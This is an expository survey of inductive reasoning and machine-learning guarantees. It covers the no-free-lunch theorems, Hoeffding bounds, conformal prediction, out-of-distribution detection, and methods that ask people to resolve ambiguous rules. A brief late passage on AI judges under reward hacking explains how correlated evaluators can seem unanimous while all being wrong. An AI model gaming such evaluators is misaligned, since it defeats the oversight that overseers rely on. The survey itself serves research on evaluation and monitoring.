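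Even people who accept that unobserved cases resemble observed ones have to decide in which respects. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far can't conclude that they will be under 40 on the next one. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" for anything that is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. If that date is still in the future, every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first observed after that date.

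David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this sort of argument into mathematics in the 1990s, with results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose that someone has tried six kinds and found all of them bad. There are four possibilities for the other two:

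| Seventh kind | Eighth kind | Mistakes if we predict "both bad" | Mistakes if we predict "both tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 2 |
| Bad | Tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty | Tasty | 2 | 0 |

Each prediction makes an average of one mistake in two, and so would a prediction that only one of the kinds is tasty. If all four possibilities are equally likely, six bad bowls don't help predict the seventh. For any number of instances, every learning method gets half of the unseen ones wrong on average across all possible labellings. This includes a method that always picks the model with the *worst* score on held-out data.

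### Whether the world is an arbitrary draw

The weak point is averaging over all labellings as if they were equally likely. This amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, because the next bowl then has a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty no matter how many bowls came before. Wolpert thought that critics who preferred another assumption had to justify it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he had to justify this one and never did.

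A weaker result still holds without that assumption. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, and works only where that preference fits the facts.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that real data match the biases of neural networks. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Almost all possible data are incompressible, and fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by 21 bits. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by far more than that. Networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns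 in general. Networks designed for photographs did well on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays, and even untrained language models were biased toward simple sequences of numbers.

This is a good answer to anyone who takes the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to expect machine learning to fail. It doesn't answer Hume, because every dataset anyone has compressed consists of observed cases. It doesn't quite answer Goodman either, since a program's length depends on the programming language, and in a language with "grue" as a basic command, "all emeralds are grue" would be the simpler rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that nobody can justify a preference for simple rules except relative to a choice of which rules to consider.

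### A random test set

An engineer can avoid the question of which rule is right by measuring how well a finished model does. This works for any model, whether it has learned the concept or a shortcut, provided that the engineer draws the test instances at random from the target population. If the model's true error rate is *p* and its error rate on *n* test instances is *q*, then a bound that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

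probability that *q* and *p* differ by more than ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40/(2*n*)), or about 1.36/√*n*. With 10,000 test instances, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.4 percentage points. If only 100 of them belong to a subgroup, the margin for that subgroup is about 13.6 points. At the same confidence level, a model that errs on 4% of the whole test set has a true error rate of at most 5.4%, but one that errs on 4 of the 100 could have an error rate as high as 17.6% in the subgroup.

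The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible error rate. For 10,000 instances, the usual approximation gives a margin of 1.0 percentage point if the error rate is 50% and 0.4 points if it is 5%.

If the model's true failure rate is *p*, it passes all *n* random trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3/*n*.

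| Random test instances | Hoeffding margin, in percentage points | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.0003% |

A system with a perfect score on 27 lighter-skinned women in South Africa's parliament could still have an error rate of about 10%. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an engineer would need about three million random trials without a failure.

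Testing many things at once widens the margin. For the margins on 50 subgroups of 100 instances to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each must grow from 13.6 points to 19.5. With 10,000 test instances, testing 1,000 models instead of one widens the margin only from 1.4 points to 2.3, provided the engineer fixed the models in advance. This may help explain why a decade of testing on the same ImageNet pictures caused so little overfitting to them, although the calculation doesn't cover the later models, which researchers designed after seeing earlier scores.

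A related bound, which Goldblum and colleagues use, works even with error measured on the training set, which the model was chosen to fit. It adds a margin to the training error that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the model. With a million randomly drawn training examples, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error rate at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. For a model of 10 million bits, the margin is more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

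### From the test set to the place of use

None of these formulas depends on the number of possible instances or on the model's subject. They hold only because the test is drawn at random, which gives every member of the population the same chance of being included. The results therefore apply only to that population, much as the Good–Turing estimate applies only to further draws from the same source.

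Spelda and Stritecky point out in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that people have to supply the assumption that the data a model is used on resembles the test data, and that sometimes they can't check it. Astronomers, for instance, use machine learning to reconstruct images of objects that nobody can observe directly. In other cases, an attacker deliberately chooses inputs unlike the test data.

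Instead of drawing instances at random, statisticians can assume that old and new instances are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Conformal prediction, which attaches error guarantees to a model's answers, relies on this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's idea that the future resembles the past. But if nobody drew the instances at random, exchangeability is a claim about the world, and Spelda and Stritecky argue that justifying it from past data would be circular.

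They recommend a guarantee that makes no such claim, from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. He proposed combining the predictions of several competing methods and giving more weight to those that have done well so far. With *m* methods and *n* rounds, the combination's success rate is at most 1.78 × √(ln *m*/*n*) below that of the best method, if the scoring meets some mild conditions. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the gap is at most 8.5 percentage points, even if an opponent chose every instance. However, the right answer must be known after each round, and if all ten methods are poor, the combination may be poor too.

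### Populations instead of distributions

Textbooks usually state results like Hoeffding's in terms of a true probability distribution that generates all the data, past and future. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that no such distribution exists, and that the idea misleads people most when the data are about society. Suppose a lender has 10 years of records on millions of borrowers, but only three of them share a particular profile, with a very high income and other good signs. Two of the three defaulted. If every profile had a true probability of default, the best estimate for this one would be two thirds. But 20 years of records might contain five such people and give a quite different figure. A sensible lender also wouldn't want to turn down the next applicant with this profile because of two defaults.

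Höltgen and Williamson start from a finite population instead. Someone draws *n* of its members as a training set, without putting any back, and at least as many remain. The researchers then count the possible draws that would mislead. For a given class of rules, the share of draws in which some rule's training error differs by more than ε from its error on the remaining members is less than

9 × (2*n*)^*h*/*h*! × exp(−ε²*n*/4).

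Here *h* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of instances that the rules can label in every possible way, and it equals 10 for rules that add up nine weighted features and apply a cut-off. With *h* = 10, 200,000 training examples and an allowed difference of 5 points, at most about one draw in 7,400 is misleading. With 100,000 examples, the formula's upper limit on the probability of a misleading draw is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

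The theorem involves only a count of draws, not probabilities. An engineer still needs a reason to think that the collection method did not favour misleading training sets before concluding that theirs is probably not one of them. Random selection provides that reason, but letting people choose which photographs to upload does not. For self-selected samples like these, Höltgen and Williamson apply Meng's identity to a model's errors. Random selection is also impossible for borrowers who haven't applied yet.

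In June 2026, Zhang, Tam and colleagues, statisticians from several national statistical offices, developed this approach further in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*. They assume a complete list of the population, a random sample from it, and a random split of the sample into a training part and a held-out part. They call training representative if the model's average prediction for each population member is the same whether that member is in the held-out part or outside the sample.

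Suppose a statistician draws two people at random from a population of four, Anna, Ben, Carla and David, then trains a model on one and holds out the other. Whether Anna is held out or is not in the sample at all, the model is equally likely to have learned from Ben, Carla or David. Errors on held-out people can therefore stand in for errors on people outside the sample. Here, as in Neyman's definition, "representative" describes a procedure rather than a particular set of data.

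The statistician can then correct the model. Suppose that 2 people in a population of 101 have a rare trait, and that one of the two has an illness nobody else has. A program draws 50 people and predicts that each of the others has the illness if the most similar person in the sample has it. Averaged over all possible samples, it predicts half the actual number of cases among the other 51. Zhang and colleagues average the predictions over many ways of splitting the sample and subtract the average held-out error. This removes the bias exactly, whatever the learning method.

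The correction makes totals right on average over all the samples the statistician might have drawn. A particular sample can still give a wrong total, and the prediction for a particular person can be wrong even when the total is right. Totals that are right on average may be enough for a statistical office counting the sick, but a patient needs the prediction about them to be right. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible for individuals.

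### Films that people never rated

Most large datasets come from what people happen to write, buy or watch, so nobody controls which instances they contain. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) proved that with such data it may be impossible to find out how good a model is.

A system that recommends films is a clear example. Its data can be set out in a table with a row for each person and a column for each film. Only a few of the cells contain ratings, and the system has to predict the others. It can do this only if tastes follow some pattern. Nickel assumes that the table has a limited rank *k*, which roughly means that *k* traits of each film and *k* matching preferences of each person determine all the ratings.

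Suppose a viewer's rating of a film is *a* × action + *b* × romance, where *a* and *b* are the viewer's preferences and we know how much action and romance each film contains. One viewer has rated a single film, which has one unit of each trait, and gave it a 4, so *a* + *b* = 4. This viewer could give a film with one unit of action and no romance a 4 (*a* = 4, *b* = 0) or a 0 (*a* = 0, *b* = 4). Both fit the data perfectly, and holding out part of the data won't help to choose between them. A rating for a second film with a different ratio of action to romance would determine *a* and *b*.

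In general, each person must have rated at least *k* films, and each film must have ratings from at least *k* people. Otherwise, infinitely many tables fit the ratings. Nickel proves that if all of these tables are equally likely, no estimate of the model's error over the whole table can be reliably close to the truth. This includes estimates that reweight the ratings to correct for how people chose what to watch.

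Nickel then fitted 100 tables of rank 50 to the ratings in MovieLens 100k, a standard dataset for testing recommendation systems. All matched the known ratings almost exactly. But for a typical unknown rating, two tables differed by 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on which two he compared.

The problem affects some people more than others. If tastes had rank 60, only 14% of the homemakers in MovieLens would have enough data for a valid test, compared with 67% of the technicians. The problem also gets worse quickly as tastes become more complex. On a book-rating site where every user rates at least eight books but most don't rate many more, everyone has enough ratings for rank 8, but at most 59% have enough for rank 10, 11% for rank 20 and 0.2% for rank 100.

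Collecting more data in the same way is a very slow remedy, because most new ratings come from the same active raters and go to the same popular films. For a typical long-tailed distribution over ten million people, Nickel calculates that it would take, on average, more than 10²¹ further ratings to get one from a randomly chosen person.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the proof treats all the remaining possibilities as equally likely, so some of the same criticism applies. Nickel excludes most of the arbitrary worlds by limiting the rank, but a viewer's age, or what similar viewers liked, might make some of the remaining tables much more plausible than others. An engineer can use such knowledge, but can't confirm from the ratings alone that it is correct for people who rarely rate anything. The result also concerns the error over all pairs of people and films, including films a person would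 never choose. Ordinary testing still works for the kinds of pair that people already rate.

Instead of relying on what people happen to rate, a company could pick 10,000 cells of the table at random and pay the people in those cells to watch and rate the corresponding films. Hoeffding's bound would then apply, and the average error would be known to within 1.4 points. Nickel's cheaper suggestion is to collect new ratings where they would best fill the gaps in the network. He argues that the same limits apply to testing whether language models can answer questions about arbitrary facts, since people write far more about some subjects than others.

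### Learning a set from its members alone

The guarantees above concern how often a model is wrong. A program that writes sentences has a different task. It sees only some members of an infinite set, and nothing outside the set, and must produce new members. In 1967 Mark Gold showed that it is often impossible to identify the set from such examples, even with unlimited data.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) present the argument as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. In a slightly simplified version, an opponent secretly picks a set from a list that both sides know. The list contains "all integers", "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up", and so on. The opponent then reveals the set's members one by one, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each number, the learner guesses the set. The learner wins if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

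The opponent begins with 0, 1, 2, 3. If the learner never guesses "0 and up", the opponent keeps counting up, and the learner loses because "0 and up" is the answer. If the learner does guess it, the opponent reveals −1 and goes on with larger numbers until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then reveals −2, and so on. Either the learner gets stuck on a wrong answer, or the opponent ends up revealing every integer, in which case the answer was "all integers" and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

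Non-members would change this completely. If the learner found out that −4 is not in the set, only four candidates would remain.

But the learner can easily name new members. Every set on the list that contains 5 also contains all larger numbers, so these belong to the opponent's set, whichever one it is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for *every* list of infinite sets, a learner can, from some point on, produce only new members of the opponent's set, as long as it can check whether a given item belongs to a given set on the list.

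Their method considers one more set on the list in each round and discards any set that lacks one of the revealed members. It marks a remaining set as critical if it lies inside every remaining set before it on the list. It then produces a new item from the last critical set it has reached. The revealed members eventually eliminate every set before the true one that doesn't fully contain it, and from then on the true set is critical. Any critical set further down the list lies inside the true set, so its members are all valid.

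This guarantee assumes nothing about probabilities and holds even if an opponent chooses the order of the examples. But it relies on two strong assumptions, that the true set is on the list and that every example is genuine. There is also no general limit on how long the learner keeps making mistakes, and it may never detect that it has stopped. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) explains that for any finite list, though, there is a fixed number of distinct examples that is always enough for the learner to stop making mistakes, whichever set is the true one and whatever order its members appear in.

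### The price in breadth

Because the learner can't tell when it has reached a safe set, it keeps moving to smaller ones. Suppose the true set is all the positive whole numbers, and the list contains sets such as "1 to 50 and the multiples of a thousand" and "1 to 500 and the multiples of a million". After the opponent has revealed the numbers up to 500, the second of these sets still fits, and producing multiples of a million is the cautious choice. These multiples are all valid, but they are a tiny part of what the learner could have produced. Researchers compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

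Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured breadth as the share of the first *N* members of the true set that the learner ever produces, as *N* grows. For the original method, this share can shrink to zero. They found another method that always covers at least an eighth. Later that year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, they raised this to a half. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal about half of the members before any learner produces them. The measure depends on the order in which the members are listed, and *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) notes that this order determines which members count as important.

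Kleinberg and Wei also let the opponent leave out some members forever, as real training sets do. A learner can still reach a point after which everything it produces is valid. If the revealed members make up at least a share α of the true set, the learner can cover at least α/2 of that set. Suppose each set on the list contains every whole number except one odd number, and the opponent reveals only even numbers. A learner could never work out which odd number is missing, but it could safely keep producing even numbers.

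*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for most lists, a large class of generators cannot cover everything without mistakes, even when the examples are drawn at random and not chosen by an opponent. This class includes generators that predict one word at a time. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that a learner must produce some invalid items to cover the set within a reasonable time, but that these can be rare. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, there is no single best compromise between error rate and breadth, because for every combination of the two there is some list for which a learner can achieve that combination and nothing stricter.

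Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for every list, a learner that also receives examples of what is not in the set can both avoid errors and cover all the unseen members in the limit. They suggest that this is one reason feedback on bad answers after the main training can reduce a language model's hallucinations without making its answers too narrow.

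## Recognising instances the sample does not cover

These guarantees do not apply to most models, because the instances they work on were not drawn at random. When an instance differs from the training data, a model can return several possible answers instead of its best guess, return no answer, or send a question to a person. All three depend on some signal that the instance is difficult, and the signals that are easiest to compute miss some of the most harmful cases.

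### Returning every plausible label

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the usual version needs only a trained model and some labelled instances it was not trained on.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to "chair", "stool" and "table", and an engineer wants the returned set to contain the right label 80% of the time. The engineer runs the model on nine held-out photographs and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly. In order, the scores are

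0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90.

For *n* held-out instances and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. For a new photograph, the engineer returns every label that scores 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives "chair" 55%, "stool" 35% and "table" 10%, the answer is "chair or stool".

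This works because, if the ten photographs are exchangeable, the new one's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set includes the right label if that label's score is in the first eight places, which happens 80% of the time. With 500 held-out instances and a target of 90%, the true rate is between 90% and 90.2%.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model still meets the target by returning long lists, but these are less useful because a list of every label always contains the correct one without helping to identify it.

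The 80% figure depends on exchangeability, so it may not hold for a photograph from a different source. If the new photograph shows a bicycle, no set made from these three labels can be right.

### Right on average, wrong for the under-25s

The guarantee is also an average over everyone. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, giving a range that is right 95% of the time. The range could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right about 95% of the time overall, if those patients are 4% of the total and the range is right for 99% of the others.

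Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for someone exactly like them. When the measurements are continuous, no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. The data then contains nobody exactly like the new patient, and the drug's effect could jump suddenly at that patient's exact values, so only an infinitely wide range would be safe.

Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right 95% of the time for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall meet this guarantee, because even if all the errors fell on a single tenth of the patients, that tenth would have an error rate of only 5%. But such ranges are very wide, and they proved that no method can meet the guarantee with substantially narrower ones.

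To get the guarantee within particular groups, an engineer can name them in advance and run the procedure separately for each, such as patients under 25 or the patients at each hospital. This requires labelled cases from every group. For a 95% target, a group with fewer than 19 held-out cases gets a set containing every possible answer. It also doesn't help with a group that nobody thought of, such as the patients without a chest drain.

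### Scores for unfamiliar instances

A model can also abstain. In the simplest method, the engineer picks a confidence level and the model answers only above it. Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 held-out photographs, but on only 12 of the 600 where its confidence exceeds 90%. Answering only those 600 cuts the error rate from 10% to 2% but leaves 400 photographs unanswered. A test that gives credit only for correct answers would score the model lower, at 588 instead of 900. As before, the 2% applies only to photographs like the held-out ones.

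Researchers have built detectors for instances that the training data does not cover. They call an instance out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to a program that tells cats from dogs. A detector computes a score for each instance and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores all measure something other than whether an instance is out-of-distribution.

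| Score | What it measures | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, such as a low top probability | Whether it is hard to choose among the known labels | A standard classifier was as confident about striped textures as about familiar photographs |
| Distance from the training examples in the network's internal features | Whether the features the network learned have unusual values | A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks barely separated dogs from them (AUC 0.54) |
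| Likelihood under a model of the training data | How common such data is | Models that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at spotting other pictures |

The first two fail for the same reason. A network trained only to tell cats from trucks doesn't have to learn how dogs differ from cats, so it confidently classifies a dog as a cat. Uncertainty scores also flag some familiar photographs as novel, because a photograph of several objects has several reasonable labels. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, uncertainty scores accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average across 14 networks.

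Likelihood under a model of the known instances is not enough to identify novel ones, though it seems a more principled measure. Suppose known instances are numbers normally distributed around 0 and novel ones are numbers normally distributed around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the known numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood. Yet if both kinds are equally common, −2 is about 400 times as likely to be a known number as a novel one.

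Adding an "anything else" category helps only with new instances that resemble the category's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines.

### Near and far

How well a detector works depends mostly on how much the new instance differs from the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard benchmark, separates near cases, which differ only in content, from far cases, which also differ in style.

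*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built on CLIP that compares a photograph with captions for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and with about 2,000 other phrases. It flags the photograph if the other phrases fit better. The detector's AUC was 0.97 on far cases and 0.82 on near ones. When its threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, it also accepted 17% of the far cases and 65% of the near ones.

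Suppose such a detector screens 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are near cases. It flags 35 of those and misses 65. It also flags 495 ordinary photographs, so only about one flag in 15 is correct. A person reviewing the flags may soon stop looking carefully.

The boundary between near and far is imprecise. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists the wildlife collection iNaturalist as near, but Xu and colleagues scored 0.998 on it.

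Better engineering will probably improve the near results, but it can't produce a detector for every kind of novelty. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to detect novelty in general, because known and novel instances may overlap. Under some conditions, novelty detection can't be learned even when they don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the no-free-lunch theorem to detectors.

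A detector learns only from known instances. If a training set of chair photographs has no bar stools, they may be a rare kind of chair that the collectors missed, or they may not be chairs. The training photographs are the same either way, so the detector will treat bar stools the same way in both cases and be wrong in one. But Fang and colleagues found conditions under which detection is learnable, including one that fits photographs with clearly different subjects and styles. They conclude that different situations need different detectors.

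### Larger models

Larger models and training sets improve detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested networks up to a large version of DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale data. To find the best that any feature-based score could do, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both ImageNet photographs and similar novel ones. A real detector would not have the novel photographs to train on. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUC stayed below 0.95, and the existing scores did worse.

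These tests, like those with CLIP, treat anything outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories as novel, but a model that learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures has probably seen many of those things. Whether such a model can recognise gaps in its own training data is harder to test, because the data is often secret and always too large to read. For language models, the best evidence is indirect. Kalai's team had a model abstain if its two answers to a question differed. This removed many wrong answers, so the outputs carry some information about what the models never learned.

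Li's team also tested BART, an older language model used here to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, it accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. This is not necessarily a serious failure, because a model can be right about examples from a dataset it wasn't trained on. One of the two, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, and the model may well get many of them right.

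### Unusual is not the same as ambiguous

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use an example in which every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. Two rules fit perfectly, one based on the animal and the other on the background, as with the small black dogs. Compare two new photographs:

| New photograph | How unusual it looks | Rule based on the animal | Rule based on the background |
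|---|---|---|---|
| A cow on grass in heavy rain, badly blurred | Very | Cow | Cow |
| A cow on sand, sharp and well lit | Hardly | Cow | Camel |

A detector for unusual pictures would flag the blurred one, even though both rules classify it correctly. It might well pass the cow on sand, because cows and sand are both familiar and only the combination is new. The cow on sand is the dangerous picture, because a model that learned to classify by background will label it a camel.

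Such a model will also be confident. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) studied choosing which instances to label by the model's uncertainty, a common way to reduce labelling. In a simple simulation with a shortcut, the model was wrong and confident over a large region, so the procedure never selected instances from that region. It selected uncertain cases that the model already got right, and the model learned little from them.

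Their remedy is to average the model's uncertainty over everything from one source, such as a camera or a country, and label examples from the sources with the highest average. If birds in Iceland appear against different backgrounds from birds in Spain, the model will be more uncertain on average about the Icelandic pictures, even if it is confidently wrong about many of them. The method improved accuracy on the worst-off groups, but it needs records of where each picture came from and sources that differ in the relevant way.

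(Disagreement between rules doesn't replace the detection of novelty. An aeroplane on grass is a "cow" by the background rule, and the animal rule has no good answer for it.)

### Asking which rule was meant

If two rules fit the data but disagree about a new instance, more analysis of the same data won't show which is right, but a person often can. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with an old story about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine. A person looking at the photographs might have noticed that the labels could refer to either tanks or sunshine, which the entry calls an inductive ambiguity, and asked which was meant.

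It differs from the usual method, which is to ask people about borderline cases. A program that had learned to identify tanks by brightness would show its user pictures of medium brightness. The user, unaware of this, would answer "not a tank" each time, and the program would learn that only very sunny pictures show tanks. Every question would be about where to draw the line for brightness, so none would test whether brightness was the right feature to use.

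Stuart Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, starts from the same problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, describes most human concepts as bundles of features that usually occur together. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain all went together, so people could define death by the heart alone. Heart surgery then separated these features. A police robot that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this separation model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to cases where the features separate, while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

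In practice, a program would notice that features that occurred together in training no longer do, work out several candidates for what the concept now covers, and either act cautiously or ask for clarification. The number of candidates could be overwhelming. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures of two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", and pictures of two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also count as a feature. Armstrong suggests looking at new, unlabelled pictures. If they show a zero above a one, the program can treat the top and bottom digits as the separate features and ignore the curves.

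Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then tested it with the coin in random places.

| Program | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
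| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person picked | 71.7% |

The ordinary program mostly moved right and reached the coin by accident. The team's method looked at 50 of the new levels, without rewards, and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be the correct ones. A person then made a single choice between two pictures. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the improved program also practised on the new levels and the ordinary one did not. It also covers only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary. Armstrong says in the interview that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or must fail.

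### Models trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn published a similar method in full. They train one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, but on unlabelled pictures from the new setting, the heads must give answers statistically independent of each other. Opposite answers are not enough, because a head that always contradicts another is using the same feature. In the example, one head would rely on the animal and the other on the background. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the engineer keeps the head that did best.

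They tried this by training on photographs in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land, then testing on photographs in which some birds were in front of the other background. Accuracy on the group it did worst on was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks. Using the same sort of questions to choose between the two ordinary networks gave only 36.0%, because the questions help only when the candidates differ, and both of these had learned the background.

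The method correctly classified 90.4% of tissue slides from a hospital absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five alternatives. It did less well on a set of celebrity faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1%, but it relied on group labels.

The method needs few labels because it chooses which pictures to have labelled. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, and in one experiment a single label was enough. With four, the method beat two others that used 128. If cows on sand make up one picture in 200, an engineer who labels pictures at random needs 200 on average to find one that separates the two rules, while an engineer who looks for a picture on which the rules disagree needs to label only one. With more candidate rules, each well-chosen yes-or-no question can eliminate half of them, so ten questions could in principle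 narrow about a thousand candidates to one. Collecting the unlabelled pictures may take more work than labelling, because they must come from the new setting before anyone knows which rule is right.

A system in long-term use would have to keep asking for help, but ideally less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) states this goal mathematically: a program should avoid disaster almost as well as its human mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. For instance, it might ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. The standard is demanding because small risks accumulate. A program that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a disaster.

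### When the intended rule is missing

A person can only choose among the candidates they are given. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, point out that if none of the candidates is the intended rule, asking the person cannot recover it. They also found that training more than two candidates brought no meaningful improvement.

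Whether the candidates included the intended rule depended on other choices. Lee's method worked best when the shortcut was right on half of the unlabelled pictures, while a rival method, D-BAT, worked best when the shortcut was wrong on all of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the shortcut held in all the unlabelled pictures too, neither method could do better than guessing. Using the second-best network design or pre-training instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. An engineer who doesn't yet know what the shortcut is can hardly make these choices in advance. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that needs no separate unlabelled set, but it still produces a limited number of candidates.

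Agreement among candidates is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works this out for several AI judges that score the same answer. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement among *J* judges is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

If five judges' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the expected variance of their scores around the group's average is only 0.08σ². The judges look nearly unanimous, although each is as inaccurate as if their errors were uncorrelated. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found in simulations that sending people the cases on which models disagreed caught fewer errors than sending the same number of cases on which the models' average answer was uncertain, though those models had not been trained to disagree.

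Asking only about disagreements has another weakness. When two candidates give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be right, so the person's reply always seems to support a candidate, even if both rest on the wrong idea. That shared error shows up only where the candidates agree and are both mistaken, so someone also has to check cases where they agree. If both are wrong on 2% of those cases, about 150 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error.
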